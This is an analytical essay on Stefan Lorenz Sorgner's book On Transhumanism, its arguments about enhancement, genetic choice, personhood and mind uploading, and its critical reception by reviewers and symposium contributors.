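# Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's "On Transhumanism": argument and reception

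## The book and the charge that transhumanism is dangerous

*On Transhumanism* (2020) is a short book by the German philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who teaches at John Cabot University in Rome. It is about transhumanism, the view that people may use technology to go beyond present human limits and should be free to do so. Transhumanists put their hopes in enhancement, the use of technology to improve human capacities beyond what treating a disease requires. Sorgner defends a modest version of the view. He treats humans as wholly natural beings and denies that any one account of the good life holds for everyone. He wants people to be free to choose whether to enhance themselves.

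### Publication and contents

Herder published the German original in 2016 as *Transhumanismus: "Die gefährlichste Idee der Welt"!?* The subtitle quotes the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Sorgner added the "!?" as a comment on Fukuyama's claim. Penn State University Press published Spencer Hawkins's English translation in hardback in December 2020 and in paperback in March 2022.

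In his introduction for American readers, Hawkins compares a translation to a transplanted organ, which the new cultural body may reject merely because it is foreign. Rojas Cortés (2022) quotes the comparison in a Spanish review. According to *Ronald F. White's Review for Choice Magazine* (2021), the introduction also describes how American society and politics have received particular biotechnologies. White adds that some critics would have liked more on transgender medicine, assisted reproduction, sport and the differences between European and American health care.

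The book has five chapters. In the first, Sorgner answers Fukuyama and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the second, he surveys enhancement through genetics, drugs, cosmetic surgery and joining bodies to machines. He is sceptical of moral enhancement, the use of such means to make people behave more morally. The third chapter separates transhumanism from two neighbouring movements, posthumanism and metahumanism. In the fourth, Sorgner argues that Friedrich Nietzsche's philosophy has a real kinship with transhumanism, a claim other scholars dispute. The fifth sets out "twelve pillars" of transhumanist discourse.

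Rojas Cortés reads the pillars as the founding ideas of a Nietzschean transhumanism. Sorgner described them more loosely in an interview, John Cabot University's *Professor Stefan Lorenz Sorgner Publishes New Book On Transhumanism*, as debates that transhumanists have had among themselves. Talovic (2021), Nyholm (in *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*) and Balistreri (in *Transhumanism According to Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*) also report on the chapter. Together, the four commentators mention the topics below. Only the first topic has a pillar number, so some of the others may belong to the same pillar.

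| Topic | Page | Attested by |
|---|---|---|
| First pillar: humans have no special rank, since no immaterial soul or divine command sets them apart from animals | 76 | Rojas Cortés |
| The "radical plurality of the good" | 84 | Nyholm |
| Better thinking as an indirect route to better morals | 86–87 | Balistreri |
| Personhood for nonhumans, and an end to ranking beings by species | 90 | Balistreri |
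| Genetic testing of embryos and genetic modification, treated as variations on upbringing | – | Talovic |
| The legal status of human-animal hybrids | – | Talovic |
| "Metasex", a plurality of sexual relations beyond the binary | 99 | Talovic |
| New forms of family, including children with three genetic parents | – | Talovic, Rojas Cortés |
| The future of education | – | Rojas Cortés |

### Fukuyama, Habermas and Sorgner's answer

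Fukuyama made his charge in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2004. He wrote that transhumanists would "deface humanity with their genetic bulldozers and psychotropic shopping malls", a line Schussler quotes in *An Incursion into 'Weak Transhumanism'*. The charge rested on an argument from his earlier book *Our Posthuman Future*, that biotechnology might destroy the characteristics all humans share as members of their species. Balistreri replies that nobody has convincingly settled which characteristics those are, and that a trait may be essential to humans without being worth keeping. His example is aggressiveness, and he credits the distinction to the philosopher Jonathan Glover.

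Sorgner himself takes up Fukuyama's worry about equality, but he deals with Habermas first. In *The Future of Human Nature* Habermas wrote of "a handful of freaked-out intellectuals" promoting a "naturalistic version of posthumanism", and of self-styled Nietzscheans with fantasies about breeding human beings. The phrases about breeding come from "Rules for the Human Zoo", a 1999 lecture by the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk that set off a German controversy over human biotechnology.

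In the book's first chapter, *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Sorgner objects that Habermas confuses transhumanism with posthumanism and wrongly associates Sloterdijk with the movement he describes. That movement is transhumanism, which grew out of naturalistic and utilitarian thought in the English-speaking world. Posthumanism is a family of theories, rooted in Continental philosophy, that reject sharp divisions such as mind and body or human and animal and deny humans a special rank. Sloterdijk's lecture asked only for reflection on the ethics of biotechnology. Sorgner attributes the alarm it caused to its vocabulary and its sources, Plato, Nietzsche and Heidegger, whom many German readers suspect of totalitarian leanings. In a talk at Tübingen in December 2005, Sloterdijk accepted biotechnology for therapy but found it morally problematic for enhancement, which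 is also Habermas's position. Sloterdijk therefore cannot be a transhumanist, since transhumanists by definition embrace enhancement.

If Sorgner reports the Tübingen talk correctly, the question about Sloterdijk is settled. This is only a limited defence of transhumanism, because Habermas also has a separate argument against parents choosing their children's genes, which does not depend on Sloterdijk. Sorgner's remaining objection is to Habermas's reassuring belief that these ideas lacked the power to spread. Sorgner accepts that this may be true in German-speaking countries, but says that elsewhere transhumanists hold posts at leading universities, bioethicists debate them at length, and novelists and film-makers have taken up their themes.

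The worry about equality is called the Gattaca argument, after a 1997 film about a society that discriminates by genes. According to this argument, enhancement would divide people into the gene rich and the gene poor, perhaps with different rights. Sorgner answers with two analogies. Health insurance in Germany pays for vaccinations that are reliable, helpful and safe, and people buy the more unusual ones themselves; insurers could handle enhancements in the same way. Mobile phones once belonged only to business leaders, but demand has since made them cheap enough for almost everyone in the West. The phone analogy seems weak for genes, because people who wait for phone prices to fall can still get one, but anyone conceived before an embryo technique became affordable can never receive it. The insurance analogy is stronger, though it depends on governments and insurers choosing to pay.

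Sorgner also anticipates the opposite complaint, that people who do not want enhancements will have to use them once everybody else does. He points out that students could hand in handwritten papers thirty years ago but now have to type them. He sees nothing necessarily wrong with that, because computers are affordable, safe and useful, and students hardly ever want to do without one. This is a surprising example from a writer who opposes any duty to enhance. It suggests that he objects to laws and moral commands but tolerates considerable pressure from institutions and custom.

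The American bioethicist Leon Kass finds wisdom in the disgust, or "yuck", that many people feel at the thought of modifying human beings. Sorgner replies that feelings depend on the story one tells. He tells a different story, about vaccination, anaesthetics and antibiotics, to which the natural response is "Yeah!" His examples show that disgust is an unreliable guide, but not that it is wrong about any particular technique.

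Sorgner argues that movements attacking liberal democracy and its norms of freedom and equality are far more dangerous than transhumanism, whose supporters, as he describes them, accept those norms. He does see moral problems in and around the movement. Some transhumanists call enhancement a duty, and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who is close to the movement, argues that parents using in vitro fertilisation ought to select the embryo with the best chance of a good life. Sorgner finds this paternalistic. In a 2026 essay, he notes that Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, used a foreword to the anti-transhumanist book *Dark Aeon* (2023) to endorse Fukuyama's assessment that transhumanism is dangerous.

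### The terms of the argument

Transhumanists hope that enhancement will produce the posthuman, but they disagree about what that would be. The futurist FM-2030 (born F. M. Esfandiary) expected a new species, with the "transhuman" as the last human stage before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks posthumans would still belong to the human species but have capacities beyond those of anyone now living. Both views bear on Fukuyama's worry, because both raise the question of whether humans and posthumans would count as moral equals. Posthumanist writers use the word differently. When the literary scholar Katherine Hayles says that humans have always been posthuman, she is redescribing present human beings, not predicting what will succeed them.

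Sorgner uses "naturalism" to mean the view that humans, including their minds, are products of evolution, have no immaterial part, and differ from other animals only in degree. On this view, reason is also an evolved capacity, not a divine spark. Sorgner therefore holds that "reason helps us pragmatically" but cannot give us truth "in correspondence with reality" (p. 51, quoted by Balistreri).

That leads to perspectivism, the view Sorgner takes from Nietzsche that judgements of fact and value are interpretations made from some standpoint. This is in obvious tension with his naturalism, which relies on the natural sciences, because perspectivism makes their findings interpretations too. Sorgner gives a practical answer in *Entering the Intellectual Discourses on "On Transhumanism"*, his reply to a group of commentators. He argues that a tested drug is the better choice for anyone who wants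 to be cured, because it has worked reliably before, and that no comparable test can decide between religions on what follows death. The drug example understates how hard it is to say whether a philosopher can defend naturalism as something that works rather than as something true.

Negative freedom is the absence of constraint by others. Sorgner values it above other political norms, although he adds in the same reply that freedom undermines itself without some equality and solidarity, since a person with no money is not free. In the interview with John Cabot University, he says that sanctions should apply only when someone directly harms another person, and that the category of "person" could include nonhuman animals.

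Sorgner calls his own position metahumanism, and he launched it with the artist and philosopher Jaime del Val in 2010. The Greek *meta* can mean both "beyond" and "between", and he intends both senses. Metahumanism goes beyond the humanist picture of a mind lodged in a body, and it lies between transhumanism and posthumanism (p. 41). Sorgner combines the two by adopting a weak version of each. Weak transhumanism holds that enhancement makes a good life more likely for many people, but it derives no legal or moral duty to enhance from that. Weak posthumanism holds that humans differ from other natural beings only by degree, but it does not require the law to change as a result. Balistreri quotes both definitions from page 54. One person can hold both views because neither imposes duties or legal changes. Sorgner still argues for some reforms, such as nonhuman personhood, but he does not think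 they follow automatically from the theory.

Sorgner explained the word "weak" when he announced the German edition in *New Transhumanism Book by Stefan L. Sorgner To Be Printed* (2016). He said it refers to his preference for parents' freedom of choice over a duty to have the best possible child, and also to the "weak thought" (*pensiero debole*) of the Italian philosopher Gianni Vattimo, who gave up the search for ultimate foundations.

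### How much the weak form claims

At the end of the first chapter, Sorgner says he believes that constant self-overcoming is central to his quality of life, that biotechnology deserves more funding, and that anaesthetics, vaccinations and antibiotics are important achievements. He hopes for more like them. He calls this a weak form of transhumanism (p. 14). Nyholm, a philosopher of technology then at Utrecht, happily agrees with all of this but is still not sure whether he would call himself a transhumanist. He remarks that very many people would accept these ideas, and that even Fukuyama potentially could. Perhaps most people in modern secular societies are transhumanists without using the word.

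Nyholm is right about that passage. Anaesthetics and antibiotics are ordinary medicine, and Habermas could approve of them. Vaccination is more interesting, because Sorgner counts it as an enhancement on the grounds that it gives a healthy body a resistance it did not have. If he is right, opponents who accept vaccines have already accepted one enhancement and need some other reason, which they may well have, for stopping there.

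Other parts of the book show how weak transhumanism differs from general optimism about technology. An optimist can welcome every new therapy and still want medicine to stop at health. Sloterdijk holds this view, so by Sorgner's own test he is not a transhumanist. Sorgner wants people to be free to go further. He also denies that human nature has a special rank that might forbid this, and he extends that reasoning to embryo selection, human-animal hybrids and children with three genetic parents, a position few general optimists share.

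### Reception

Early reviews of the German edition came from Damberger and Hebert (2016), in *Book review*, and from Mali, in *S. Sorgner, Transhumanismus* (2017). Mali reads the book as a defence of transhumanism against conservative prejudice. Reviewers of the translation were mostly friendly too. Talovic, in the *Journal of Posthumanism*, calls it "a well-rounded, provocative philosophy piece" and praises its clear language and a stance that neither celebrates the most controversial transhumanist ideas uncritically nor dismisses them out of fear of the new. The publisher's page reprints Talovic's praise without naming Talovic. Talovic called the book a noteworthy event within "(not only) posthuman scholarship", but the page replaces the words in brackets with an ellipsis, which narrows the compliment.

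Rojas Cortés goes further and sees the book as laying the foundations of a philosophically serious transhumanism. On this reading, the most dangerous idea is refusing to revise our understanding of ourselves to meet the demands of the present. Evans (2022), in *Review of On Trans-humanism*, finds Sorgner's account of transhumanism's intellectual origins productive on balance but has reservations about what it leaves out.

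White is harder to place. His short notice for *Choice* describes more than it judges, and stresses Sorgner's hostility to government bans and regulation. It lists things that various critics might have wanted, among them an answer to whether a human with a computer for a brain would still be human. It also contains a mistake. White writes that European critics of biotechnology introduced "transhumanism" as a term of disparagement. The biologist Julian Huxley, an advocate of the idea, coined it in a 1951 article, "Knowledge, Morality, and Destiny", as Sorgner's first chapter says. (The chapter has a slip of its own about the family: it makes Julian the uncle of Darwin's defender Thomas Henry Huxley, who was his grandfather.)

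The most sustained criticism came from a May 2021 symposium organised by the philosophers Florin Lobonț and Aura Schussler. Nyholm and other speakers criticised the book in turn, and Sorgner answered each one. According to John Cabot University's *On Transhumanism* notice, the papers became the inaugural issue of *Deliberatio*, a philosophy journal of the West University of Timișoara in Romania. Three of the issue's nine commentators wrote on Nietzsche; others discussed parents' responsibility, future generations, the risks of artificial intelligence and access to technology in Africa. Sorgner's written reply closes the issue. The exchange was later republished as the first part of *Metahumanism, Euro-Transhumanism and Sorgner's Philosophy*, a collection of 28 articles. In their *Introduction*, Schussler and Balistreri present it alongside debates on two later books by Sorgner, *We Have Always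 Been Cyborgs* and *Philosophy of Posthuman Art*.

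## Choosing children's genes and the many forms of the good life

The last of the book's twelve pillars is about education, including what parents teach at home. According to Beranek in *The Metahumanities*, Sorgner argues there that raising a child and enhancing its genes have the same structure, so people should judge them in the same way. Sorgner (2015) made the argument in more detail before the book, answering Habermas point by point in *The Future of Education*. That article deals with modification, in which doctors alter an embryo's genes, and not with selection, in which parents choose among several embryos after testing them.

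### The argument from upbringing

Parents pass on a culture, and with it some idea of what is good, to children too young to agree or refuse. Parents who changed an embryo's genes would also be deciding for a child who cannot yet decide. If parents did neither, the child's genes would be left to what Sorgner calls "genetic roulette", and the child would grow up without guidance, like Kaspar Hauser, the nineteenth-century German foundling who claimed to have grown up alone in a dark cell. Parents usually love their children and have some experience of life, so Sorgner expects their choices to turn out better, as a rule, than chance or neglect, if the methods are reliable. Anyone who approves of upbringing therefore has a reason to approve of genetic modification, and should judge good and bad cases of both by similar standards.

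The two alternatives are not equally bad, though. A child without any guidance would barely function, whereas almost everybody who has ever lived got their genes by chance. People at Sorgner's talks have raised a version of this objection, saying that newborns need care to survive but do not need modified genes. He replies by citing epigenetics, the study of how experience and environment can switch genes on and off. Because upbringing may alter how genes work, he says, upbringing and genetic modification are not independent, and if one is necessary then so is the other. This does not follow, because education could affect gene activity in every child without giving any parent a need to edit an embryo.

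The appeal to experience is also weaker for genes. Parents know from their own lives what it is like to be shy or forgetful, and they can watch how a child responds to piano lessons and stop the lessons if she is miserable. Hardly any parent has comparable experience of choosing genes.

### Habermas on what cannot be undone

Habermas's main objection, as Sorgner reports it, is that people can reverse the effects of their education but not those of a genetic change. His other worries depend on this one. A person whose parents had fixed part of her nature would not be the sole author of her life. She might see herself as something made rather than grown. Her relationship with the people who designed her would also be unequal, because she could never design them.

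Sorgner denies that genetic changes must be permanent. He discusses a deaf couple who chose a deaf sperm donor to have a deaf child. If parents could one day cause deafness of the inner ear by altering genes, the grown child could still ask a surgeon for an implant. Sorgner concedes that this would change the trait but not the gene. He then suggests acting on the gene itself with small interfering RNA (siRNA), molecules that can silence a gene. An adult who disliked the brown eyes his parents had picked for him might, in theory, ask doctors to change the colour this way. Sorgner also cites an early trial of gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness, in which a patient's sight improved modestly.

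He concludes more from these examples than they support. The doctors in the trial treated a disease rather than undoing anyone's earlier choice. Silencing a gene in an adult also cannot undo its earlier effects on the developing body and brain, so a man could hardly recover the height or temperament he would otherwise have had.

Sorgner is more convincing about education. Aristotle held that people form settled dispositions by repeating an action and cannot get rid of them afterwards. Sorgner adds everyday skills, such as riding a bicycle, and figures from psychiatry, where only 10 to 15 per cent of patients with obsessional neuroses recover. The psychiatric cases concern illness and trauma more than upbringing. His best example is a child's mother tongue, which parents impose without asking and which hardly anyone can unlearn.

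So permanence alone does not separate genes from upbringing. A better argument for Habermas, which Sorgner partly states, is that a child can object to how she is being raised, while an embryo cannot object to a choice of genes. She can refuse the piano, quarrel with her parents' religion and tell them at sixteen that they got it all wrong, and they may change course. Sorgner replies that Habermas is assuming a rational subject who stands outside nature, which is implausible after Darwin. But even a thorough naturalist can recognize this difference between children and embryos.

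Sorgner has good answers on authorship and equality. Nobody chooses her own genes, and he argues that parents who choose them instead of leaving them to chance change the child's starting point without limiting her freedom. This is truer of a good memory than of deafness, which closes some paths even if it opens others. Balistreri adds that genes supply only predispositions, which the child may cultivate or neglect. As for equality, parents and small children are already unequal, and nobody gives up the ideal of equality because of that.

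Habermas accepts gene therapy for clear diseases because he thinks it does not attack the child's autonomy, and he allows parents to promote health and a longer life. Sorgner asks why parents may not then use enhancement to lengthen their children's lives. He also objects, fairly, that Habermas never defines disease, even though the distinction between therapy and enhancement depends on it. Habermas's acceptance of gene therapy suggests that irreversibility was never his whole case against enhancement, since curing an embryo of a disease is irreversible too.

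### Parents and the state

Sorgner does not avoid the word "eugenics". In *Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, a magazine interview, he told Manzocco that transhumanism affirms versions of liberal eugenics, in which individuals and not governments make the choices, and that he finds central parts of it morally justified. He separates it from the eugenics of the Third Reich partly by definition, since he does not call the result enhancement when a government decides what to do with people's genes.

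Sorgner also argues that when large groups of citizens disagree, a democracy should legalise whichever option leaves more freedom. For example, some people regard an embryo as the equal of an adult, while others see it as a collection of cells with a special potential. He thinks a liberal state should let both groups live by their own principles.

The comparison with education makes it harder to keep the state out of genetic choices, because governments compel children to go to school. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Balistreri quotes, argues that the reasons for compulsory education could also justify subsidies for enhancement, or even an obligation to use it. Sorgner could reply that he is comparing genes only with what parents do at home, but the law limits what parents may do there too, and sometimes requires things of them. *Posthuman oder Übermensch. War Nietzsche ein Transhumanist?*,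 a German article on Nietzsche, uses the comparison to argue against genetic manipulation. Even if genes and upbringing are alike, we still have to decide how much freedom parents should have over either.

### No single good life

Sorgner would leave the decision to parents because he doubts that anyone can say what a good life contains for everybody. He rejects every "nonformal" account, meaning one with definite content, because people's "physiopsychological requirements differ too greatly" (p. 84, quoted by Nyholm). *Is There a "Moral Obligation to Create Children with the Best Chance ..."?* (Sorgner 2014) gives everyday examples of traits that may not benefit everyone. Sorgner is grateful that he can forget the bad things friends have done to him, so a stronger memory might not make his life better. High intelligence might not help a child who lives among fools.

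Like Sorgner, Habermas doubts that anyone can list qualities that benefit every human being, and he is sceptical even about intelligence, humour and patience. He concludes that parents should not choose such qualities for a child, whereas Sorgner concludes that nobody should stop them. The shared premise seems to favour Habermas slightly. If people's needs differ as much as Sorgner says, a child's needs may also differ from her parents', as when two ambitious athletes have a daughter who wants to read. The parents' experience would then be a poorer guide to what is good for her than the argument from upbringing requires.

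In *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, his reply to critics of his next book, *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, Sorgner also argues that if there are many kinds of good life, a change that leaves someone needing less food and water can count as an enhancement, and deafness might be an advantage in some cultural settings. This is consistent, but it makes "enhancement" a very broad term. Almost any alteration could be an enhancement for somebody, so the theory gives parents who want to enhance a child no guidance on what to change.

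Nyholm objects to the theory of value itself. Sorgner follows Nietzsche in holding that values change, and that permanent ones would need something like Plato's world of ideas, eternal forms that exist apart from human beings (pp. 60–61, quoted by Nyholm). Nyholm thinks this is a false choice. Expressivist philosophers such as Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn treat moral statements as expressions of commitment, but they can still commit themselves to norms for everyone. Others, including T. M. Scanlon, hold that ethics, much like other subjects, has its own standards of good and bad reasoning and needs no supernatural objects to support them. Disagreement also doesn't prove that nobody is right. Someone can consistently say that knowledge and mutual care belong to any good life while acknowledging that other people disagree.

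Sorgner has a partial defence, because his premise on page 84 is that people need different things, not that they hold different opinions. One person may thrive on risk and another on routine. But even if needs vary, some things may be good for nearly everyone. Sorgner himself says that most people regard more years of health as good for their quality of life.

Nyholm's second point is harder to answer. Sorgner considers negative freedom, the absence of constraint by others, a great achievement. If he can uphold that norm without Platonic forms, others can uphold further norms in the same way. And the plurality of the good does not by itself justify freedom. A ruler could agree that his subjects flourish in many different ways and not care whether any of them do. Sorgner also needs the substantive moral claim that each person's flourishing matters.

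In his reply, Sorgner agrees that he cherishes negative freedom but denies that this makes it generally valid. When he affirms a norm, he says, he means only that it appeals to him and that he is trying to make it dominant. He calls norms "human-made fictions" that prevail when enough people, or enough powerful people, share them, and he is glad that many people today share this one. His position is consistent, but it grants Nyholm most of what he asked for. On this view, a defender of parental duty or of moral enhancement may promote a favourite norm on the same terms.

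Sorgner can offer three arguments to someone who rejects negative freedom, such as a religious authoritarian. He can show that some of their norms rest on justifications they no longer believe, remind them that they would not enjoy living under somebody else's religion, and point to the Third Reich. These arguments may well persuade a person who is afraid of coercion, but they give no reason to someone who expects to do the coercing and likes the idea. Sorgner cannot tell that person that he is mistaken about morality. He can only oppose him, and he describes his own work as taking a side "in a war over values".

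Danaher (2023), in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, raises a related objection to *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*. If no ethical claim is true, we have as much reason to accept that shorter healthy lives are good as to accept the opposite. Danaher cannot see why anyone should then embrace transhumanism, or why Sorgner writes books to persuade people. The point about motivation seems overstated, since people often campaign for things they merely care about. But Danaher is right that Sorgner often writes as if his claims were more than expressions of what he cares about. When he calls another philosopher's principle immoral, most readers will take him to mean that the principle is wrong, not that it conflicts with a fiction he prefers.

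### What parents owe their children

Sorgner calls Savulescu's principle that parents have a duty to select the most promising embryo immoral. He asks readers to imagine three embryos. The first will probably grow into a clever homosexual adult with an excellent memory; the second will be strong and exceptionally healthy; the third will be brilliant, very aggressive and long-lived. He sees no obvious way to rank them. Even if parents could rank them, a later round of fertilisation might always produce a better embryo, so they would never know when to stop.

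He also compares selecting an embryo with choosing a partner to have children with, since both choices shape a child's genes. If parents have a duty to pick the best embryo, he argues, people also have a duty to pick the partner likely to give them the best children, a conclusion he finds repugnant. He defends procreative autonomy, the view that any choice parents make freely is permissible. A poor couple in wartime, for instance, might prefer a child with a weaker memory, who would forget more of what she saw. He even calls it "violent" to tell parents that they chose wrongly. When the philosopher Russell Blackford objected to the word, Sorgner explained that he uses "violence" very broadly, for acts that need not harm anyone and are sometimes justified.

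Balistreri agrees that freedom is central but thinks parents need more guidance than this. He quotes a passage from the 2015 article in which Sorgner relies on parents' love and experience. The passage is not from *On Transhumanism*, but the book's stress on negative freedom invites the same criticism. Balistreri argues that love and experience are not enough once parents can shape a child's life deeply and irreversibly. He holds that a life can be worth living and still be full of torment, and that responsible parents should aim higher. He asks them to have a child with a good chance of a good life, not the best possible child.

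Because of this difference, Sorgner's arguments against Savulescu mostly do not apply to Balistreri. Parents who want to spare a child severe suffering do not have to rank the three embryos, and can stop once they find one with decent prospects. In his reply to Balistreri in the symposium on the book, Sorgner discusses reason but not responsibility. The closest he comes to an answer is his complaint about the violence of moral blame.

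Balistreri gives the example of an embryo edit that would make a child far more resistant to a coronavirus. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made a similar edit to the embryos of twin girls, to try to protect them from HIV. If such an edit were safe and cheap, and the virus often killed, both philosophers would allow it, and neither would mind that it improves a healthy embryo instead of curing a sick one. They disagree about a couple who refuse. On Sorgner's view of procreative autonomy, the couple do nothing wrong, whatever their reason. For Balistreri, the reason matters. He might accept doubts about side effects, but he sees no virtue in blindly trusting nature when a child may die as a result. He also considers the benefit to other people, since each resistant person brings a community closer to ending an epidemic.

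Balistreri's argument is stronger in this case. People can think the couple are making a bad mistake without wanting the police involved, and Sorgner's broad notion of violence is hard to reconcile with that ordinary attitude. Sorgner's caution makes more sense when the disease is mild or the edit uncertain. Balistreri admits that it is not easy to say exactly what parents owe their children, and he does not decide whether a liberal state could ever make enhancement compulsory.

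### Longer lives and people not yet born

Although people have different ideas of the good life, in practice most of them want to live longer in good health, though Nietzsche did not. Garasic, in *Some of the Critical Aspects of Sorgner's "On Transhumanism"*, points out that the book quickly dismisses immortality because the solar system will end some day, and so never says whether people should try to live for a thousand years. He finds the question pressing because companies already sell the hope of a longer life. One American firm, Ambrosia, gave older customers transfusions of plasma from young donors until it closed in 2019, after the Food and Drug Administration had criticised the lack of evidence. Garasic worries about who would get such treatments and about how longer lives would affect the planet. He doubts that Sorgner can combine much longer human lives with care for the environment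 and a view that gives humans no special rank.

On the last page of the book, Sorgner notes that average life spans exceed eighty years in Europe, North America and Australia but reach only about fifty in Nigeria (p. 105, quoted by Garasic). Garasic asks what Sorgner proposes to do about this. Leo Igwe, another contributor to the symposium, makes the related complaint that transhumanist writers overwhelmingly describe the West's technological situation. Sorgner calls this a central concern and says that many transhumanists have neglected it. He then argues that offering people in other cultures tested medicines at prices they can afford is not neo-colonialism. That argument is sound as far as it goes, but it answers a different criticism. Igwe's criticism is about whose lives transhumanists write about, and Sorgner's own model of fair access, in the book's first chapter, was German health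 insurance.

Sorgner replies to Garasic that moral respect depends on the capacity to suffer. The earth cannot suffer, so he finds talk of its health meaningless. He says nobody can harm people who do not exist yet, because they cannot suffer either. In his view, an individual who plans to have no children need not care about future generations, but states should, because they have an interest in continuing to exist and need people to do so. He also expects technology to ease the conflict. Citing the researcher Max Roser, he argues that birth rates fall as health and education improve, so that the world's population will probably never reach twelve billion and the climate will benefit. The climate might benefit, but people in rich countries have few children and still produce far more emissions per head than people in poor ones.

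Sorgner's claim that nobody can harm the unborn fits badly with his defence of choosing their genes. That defence depended on the child's interests, which parents would serve by using reliable methods and giving her a better start. But parents might order a careless edit, and their daughter might develop a painful disease at ten. Sorgner may mean only that nobody suffers before she exists. He can then say that the parents harmed her, since the suffering comes later, but people who warm the climate now may equally harm someone born in 2060. Or he may mean that individuals owe nothing to anyone who does not exist yet. Then the daughter has no complaint either, and there is no obvious moral reason why the edit had to be reliable. The embryo's existence at the time of the edit does not help him, because his test is suffering and an early embryo cannot suffer.

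Sorgner could make a more careful argument from his own distinction between selection and modification. Parents who select a different embryo get a different child. A girl with a hard life cannot complain that they should have picked another embryo for her sake, because she would then not exist, a puzzle Derek Parfit made famous. But if her parents had modified the embryo she grew from, she could complain that with more care they could have given her a better life. Sorgner could then tolerate a wide range of selections and still condemn a reckless edit. In his reply to Garasic, he relies on the looser observation that parents usually, though not always, have an interest in their children's well-being. To cover children whose parents lack that interest, he would need the theory of responsibility that Balistreri asked for.

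## Minds, machines and the risks of technology

Sorgner uses suffering as the test of moral respect partly because his view of the mind rules out using reason. He writes in *On Transhumanism* that transhumanists must reject Descartes' and Kant's picture of the human being, because a naturalistic account leaves no room for "nonmaterial reason" (p. 51, quoted by Balistreri). Because reason evolved, he treats it as a useful tool rather than a source of truth.

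That conclusion goes further than the premise supports. Evolved abilities are often useful because they are accurate. A monkey that misjudges the distance to the next branch will not leave many descendants. Evolution gives us more reason to distrust our thinking about God or the ultimate nature of things, where mistakes did our ancestors little harm, than our judgments of distance.

Sorgner's account of mind also explains why he cares so much about bodies. Álvaro Urrutia Soto points out in a review of the book that in Plato's *Alcibiades* the body is one of a person's belongings, so improving it does not improve the person. Sorgner thinks a person is mind and body together, so improving the body does improve the person.

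Balistreri shares Sorgner's doubts about reason but thinks Sorgner should take them further. In the book, Sorgner still gives reason the central role in morality, because it allowed people to develop rules that favour cooperation. Balistreri would give that role to sympathy, as Hume and Darwin did. Because other animals also have feelings, this would narrow the gap between them and humans, as Sorgner wants.

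Sorgner agrees that reason needs rethinking. He now says that each being has its own reason, similar enough to that of others for practical purposes. When he orders apple pie in a restaurant, he usually gets it, even if he and the waiter have slightly different concepts of it. He also holds that having reason no longer entitles anyone to respect, as it did when people took it for a divine spark. Balistreri also asked whether thought or feeling makes people behave well, but Sorgner does not address that question.

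### Persons who are not human

Schussler sets out the case made by several posthumanist thinkers, including Rosi Braidotti, Cary Wolfe and Francesca Ferrando, that transhumanism is human-centred, a shadow of Renaissance and Enlightenment humanism. Julian Huxley described transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and the sociologist Steve Fuller considers humans a privileged species because they can understand the whole evolutionary process.

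Sorgner replies that if transhumanism were essentially human-centred, every transhumanist would be too, but he, David Pearce and James Hughes all want some nonhuman animals to count as persons. In FUTURES Podcast's *We Have Always Been Cyborgs w/ Stefan Lorenz Sorgner* (2022), he mentions Sandra, a zoo orangutan in Argentina who won legal recognition as a person. In the book, he adds that ending the ranking of beings by species will also change how humans relate to machines (p. 90, quoted by Balistreri). In his reply to the symposium, he says that embodied AI systems might one day qualify as persons.

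This shows that a transhumanist does not have to put humans first. Braidotti and the others could still be right that most of the movement does put them first.

Sorgner's alternative has its own difficulties. He acknowledges that it usually implies that some human beings are not persons, but he does not say which ones. He also holds that a being deserves more respect the more it can suffer, while admitting that nobody can reliably measure this capacity. The rule would be odd even with a perfect measure, because an anxious man may be capable of more suffering than his placid brother, yet hardly anyone would say that he deserves more respect.

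Many posthumanists dislike dividing the world into persons and everything else. Sorgner answers that personhood can come in degrees, and that it is a useful fiction which protects individuals from paternalism. He fears that if relationships counted morally, others could judge a person by her friends' drug habits. This is unfair to the view he criticises, because someone can believe that being a daughter brings special duties without holding a daughter responsible for her father's crimes.

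According to Schussler and Balistreri, Fuller makes the opposite criticism, that Sorgner ties humanity too closely to human biology. Fuller would count as human anyone who passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to converse so that a judge cannot tell it from a human, and he thinks this could extend humanity to animals and machines. This seems a poor way to include animals, since a dog would fail and a fluent chatbot might pass. Sorgner's test includes the dog, but includes the chatbot only if it can suffer.

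### Cyborgs and uploaded minds

The book defines cyborg enhancement as joining living organisms to machines, digital or otherwise (p. 12). One of its examples is the athlete Oscar Pistorius, who ran on prosthetic legs. In his interview with John Cabot University, Sorgner says he expects computers to move from people's pockets into their bodies, with a display connected to the optic nerve and text typed by thought. Sensors would detect diseases early, perhaps before they begin, much as engineers monitor machines to replace parts before they break. Researchers at Tufts University have already built a sensor that sits on a tooth and tracks what its wearer eats.

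Sorgner says humans have always been cyborgs. "Cyber" comes from the Greek for a helmsman, and parents steer their children when they teach them to speak, which he calls our first upgrade. The comparison makes implants sound familiar, but it leaves out people's worries that an implant could be hacked or that its maker could stop supporting it, neither of which can happen to a mother tongue.

Sorgner is much less enthusiastic about mind uploading, the idea of copying a personality onto a computer. Talovic (2021) notes that the book does not entirely dismiss it but puts more realistic matters first. In the university interview he calls it "highly implausible", because we have no reason to claim that consciousness can exist in silicon. On the podcast he says it will not happen in the next hundred years, if ever. He compares the debate to medieval discussions of how many angels fit on the point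 of a needle, which made sense to people who believed in angels. He worries that governments will spend money on it that could relieve suffering now.

In the podcast, Sorgner also draws on physics to discuss mind uploading. Computers store everything as ones and zeros. If nature is fundamentally continuous, he argues, converting a person into digital form must lose something, and what is lost might be essential to who she is. If nature comes in smallest units, as the Planck constant may suggest, uploading could work in principle. He leaves open which is true.

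The argument proves less than it seems to, whether or not nature comes in units. A digital recording of a violin also loses something, but nobody can hear the difference if the recording is good enough. Uploading would fail only if the mind depended on the details that the copy left out. And even if nature did come in units, a perfect simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet, and a perfect digital description of a brain might likewise not be conscious.

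Sorgner's naturalism rules out a soul that the computer would fail to capture, but it also leaves open whether a mind needs living cells. He points out that every conscious being we know of is alive and carbon-based. That is some evidence that a mind does need living cells, but everything that played chess was also alive until machines began to play it in the last century.

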